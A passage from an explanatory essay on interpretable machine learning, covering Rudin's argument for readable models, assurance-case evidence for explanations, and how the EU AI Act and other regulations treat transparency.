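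This works only if the layers agree. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) discusses the problem for classifiers that label a text by a vote among the most similar training texts. Suppose nine texts vote, five for "harmful" and four for "harmless". Showing all nine explains the label completely. Showing only the nearest three is simpler, but two of them might be from the harmless group, so the short explanation would contradict the label. Picking three that support the label would remove the contradiction but hide how close the vote was. Adding "five of nine" to the three examples would show the reader that the vote was close enough to look into.

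A reader also needs to know the top layer's error. If she doesn't, as with the simplified circuit diagrams by Lindsey and colleagues, she can't tell whether her question requires the more detailed layer. A language model's summary has the same problem and may also contain mistakes that aren't in the layer below.

Many readers may never open the lower layers, just as the agents in *AuditBench* often ignored a useful tool. A rare exception that could injure someone therefore belongs in the top layer, even if this leaves no room for a common but harmless one.

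### Using a simpler model instead

It may be easier to change the system than to lengthen the explanation. An engineer could add a lock that keeps the machine still whenever B to G are all yes. "The machine never starts while A is no" would then be true without exception.

A developer can go further and replace the whole system with a model that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is usually the right choice when a decision seriously affects someone's life. Her argument has four main premises:

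1. When the data come in a table with meaningful columns, such as age and income, a readable model can often be about as accurate as an opaque one.
2. A readable model is its own exact explanation, while a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere.
3. People can't trust an explanation that is sometimes wrong, or the model it explains.
4. For high-stakes decisions, building a readable model costs less than living with a flawed one.

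The third premise is too strong. Rudin says that if an explanation agrees with a model 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which. This objection is serious when the errors could be anywhere, but much weaker when readers can tell which cases the explanation doesn't cover, as with "It depends on A, unless B to G are all yes, in which case ask an engineer."

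#### Evidence from tabular data

Rudin's best-known example for the first premise is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The three-rule model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries.

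COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is a trade secret. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it. COMPAS is therefore stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity. A 2018 competition on credit data is a better test of complexity. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it, but readable models predicted just as well.

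INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a broader comparison across 90 tabular datasets, in which the readable models were limited to seven rules, leaves or coefficients. The best opaque model did better on 69 percent of the datasets, usually by a little but occasionally by a lot. The article seems to report this figure backwards, saying that a readable model would lose no accuracy on almost 70 percent.

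In the same comparison, readable models trained on an opaque model's predictions did slightly better on average than those trained on the original data, perhaps because the opaque model had filtered out noise. Eshbaugh found the opposite in several cases, so a developer should try both.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, making it more complex in stages and measuring the improvement at each stage. It cites a finding by Hand that simple models often have more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether that is enough for a safety assessment depends on which cases only the complex model predicts correctly.

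Finding a good readable model can take time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. Some methods usually predicted quantities better than others. For yes/no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little indication of which to choose. Methods that try to keep the model as small as possible also took much longer to train.

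#### What a simpler model leaves out

Rudin describes a way to build readable models that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{size of the model}$$

With λ at 0.005 and size counted in rules, an extra rule has to correct at least half a percent of cases. Suppose a learning program used this method to learn the guard program's behaviour. A plain list of rules needs two extra rules for the exception, one for each value of A. On the full table of 1,024 inputs, the two rules together correct 1.6 percent of cases, so the learning program would keep both. On factory records, they correct about one case in a million, so it would drop them.

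The new machine would follow A alone, and "It depends on A" would explain it perfectly. But if an engineer had added the exception so that the machine could move and release a trapped worker, the simpler machine would leave him trapped. Replacing the model removes the error from the explanation but introduces one into the decisions, so the assessor still has to check which cases the simpler version gets wrong.

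#### Does the argument apply to language models?

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. Limited data often allow many different models to predict about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that a large set probably contains at least one simple model.

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) reply that Rudin hasn't shown that these sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. They add that a decision tree becomes unreadable if it grows big enough, and that finding a small accurate one may take impractically long. Rudin has partial answers to the last two objections. Each decision by a large logical model can still have a short reason, and her group's software found the three-rule model in under a minute. The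 short reasons would help a defendant more than an assessor, who has to check the whole model.

Crook and colleagues offer language as their main counterexample. After decades of work with simpler methods, only very large networks learned to write coherent text, probably because the task depends on patterns too complicated for a simple model. Rudin's advice therefore gives little help to someone assessing a chatbot, though the counterexample doesn't refute her claim about tables.

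Su and colleagues offer a compromise for narrow language tasks that keeps a language model's internal features but replaces its last step with a readable classifier, such as a decision tree or a vote among similar texts. The new classifiers performed about as well as the original models at detecting toxic speech and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The difference was statistically significant in 12 to 27 percent of the comparisons, and sometimes favoured the new classifier. However, the explanation covers only the last step, so it shows which training texts are close to a new one but not why the network placed them close together.

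Crook and colleagues want a fair comparison that includes the time each approach takes, though they don't reject Rudin's conclusion outright. If a team could spend six months building a readable model, it should also ask what it could learn by studying the opaque one for six months.

### An explanation as evidence

In an assurance case, an explanation has to support a specific claim. *The Explainability Trilemma* recommends recording which trade-off the developers have accepted, how large the resulting error is and which inputs they have assumed. It also recommends having a way to detect when those assumptions fail, a plan for responding, and a description of how people will use the explanation. A saliency map for reviewing past accidents may need a different level of fidelity from one a doctor relies on during treatment.

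For the guard program, the two explanations support different claims:

| | "It depends on A" | The same, reversed when B to G are all yes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The machine stays still when A is no, except about once in two million uses | The machine follows this rule exactly |
| Inputs | Those the factories meet now | All 1,024 combinations |
| Error | About one decision in a million | None |
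| Evidence | Records of millions of uses | One test of each combination |
| The claim lapses if | B to G are all yes more often | Someone changes the program |

The longer explanation is easier to support because a computer can run 1,024 tests almost instantly, and the result doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. Establishing the short rule's error rate takes much more evidence. Even a year's records with ten exceptions in ten million uses are compatible with a true rate from about five to 18 per ten million.

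Most real systems have too many possible inputs to test completely, so the assessor can only make a claim like the one for the short rule. To claim with 95 percent confidence that an explanation is wrong less than once in ten million uses, she needs about 30 million tests on inputs drawn from the operating distribution, without a single disagreement. With only 3,000 such tests, she can claim only that the error rate is below one in a thousand.

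The case should also state in advance what evidence would end the claim. For the short rule, the manufacturer could count how often B to G are all yes at once, since watching the six sensors separately could miss a shared fault. With ten million uses a year, all six should be yes slightly less than once a month. Four or more such events in one month would occur by chance only about once in eight years, so the manufacturer could reasonably withdraw the claim at that point and investigate.

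An explanation that matches a network's outputs isn't enough to support a claim about what causes them. An assurance case that says a network responds to lung shadows should report what happened when researchers altered the shadows and left the rest of the image unchanged. If the network is retrained, this evidence no longer supports the claim, because the new version might respond to something else.

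### What the rules ask for

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use the system. Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role in it and of its main elements.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the part of the Act that contains Article 13 will now apply on these dates:

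| Kind of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in areas listed in Annex III | Recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, or their safety components | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by its compliance date falls under the Act only if its developer later makes a significant change to the design, although separate rules apply to systems for public authorities. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model released in November 2027 without Article 13 ever applying to it.

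The status of Article 86 is less clear. It was not postponed, but it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" were postponed. People may find it difficult to rely on this right until December 2027.

In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, issued joint transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. *The Explainability Trilemma* reports that, under these principles, manufacturers should communicate how the model reaches its outputs "when this information is available and easily understood". The UK Ministry of Defence requires the relevant people to "understand AI systems and their outputs", and wants developers to justify and document their design choices.

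### Do these rules demand the impossible?

Rao says that some proposed regulations implicitly set standards that are mathematically impossible to meet. *The Explainability Trilemma* makes a similar charge against the rules above, arguing that they assume powerful systems can have explanations that are both faithful and easy to understand. If the theorems rule out such explanations, no developer of a powerful system could comply.

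The wording of the rules doesn't support such a strong charge. The impossibility theorems apply to explanations that must match a complex system on every input, and none of these rules requires that. Article 13 requires enough transparency for appropriate use. A bank could use a credit score appropriately with an explanation that is wrong about 1 percent of applicants, as long as it knew this and had a person review doubtful cases. Article 86 requires the main elements of a decision, so the explanation can leave out the rest. The medical principles exempt information that is unavailable or hard to understand. The Ministry of Defence's requirement is the most open-ended, but people can understand a system well enough to operate it safely without being able to predict everything it does.

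A better criticism is that the rules don't set an acceptable level of error. "Sufficiently transparent" could describe an explanation tested on a million cases or a chart that nobody has tested. The exception in the medical principles could also favour the manufacturers who know least about their own models. Rudin similarly complained that the EU's data protection law left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful.

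Technical standards could settle this for the AI Act. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that systems meeting the official standards will count as complying with the corresponding duties. But the standards are late, which is one reason for the postponement, and the new dates will not move if the standards are delayed again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only allowed more time. She objects to the burden on developers, which could be excessive even if they can meet every duty.

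The best explanation method varies between systems and new ones keep appearing, so regulators have good reason not to prescribe one. They could still require developers to report, for every explanation, the inputs it covers, its measured error on those inputs and the conditions under which it no longer holds. A developer who had tested an explanation properly would already have most of this information.

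Rudin proposes two rules about the model itself. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes uses if a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. To enforce the ban, someone would have to decide what counts as readable and as equal performance. The reporting rule would avoid most disputes over those definitions and let an assessor see how much accuracy the opaque model adds. If it adds only 0.2 percentage points, for example, she can ask whether the gain justifies a system that is so much harder to check.
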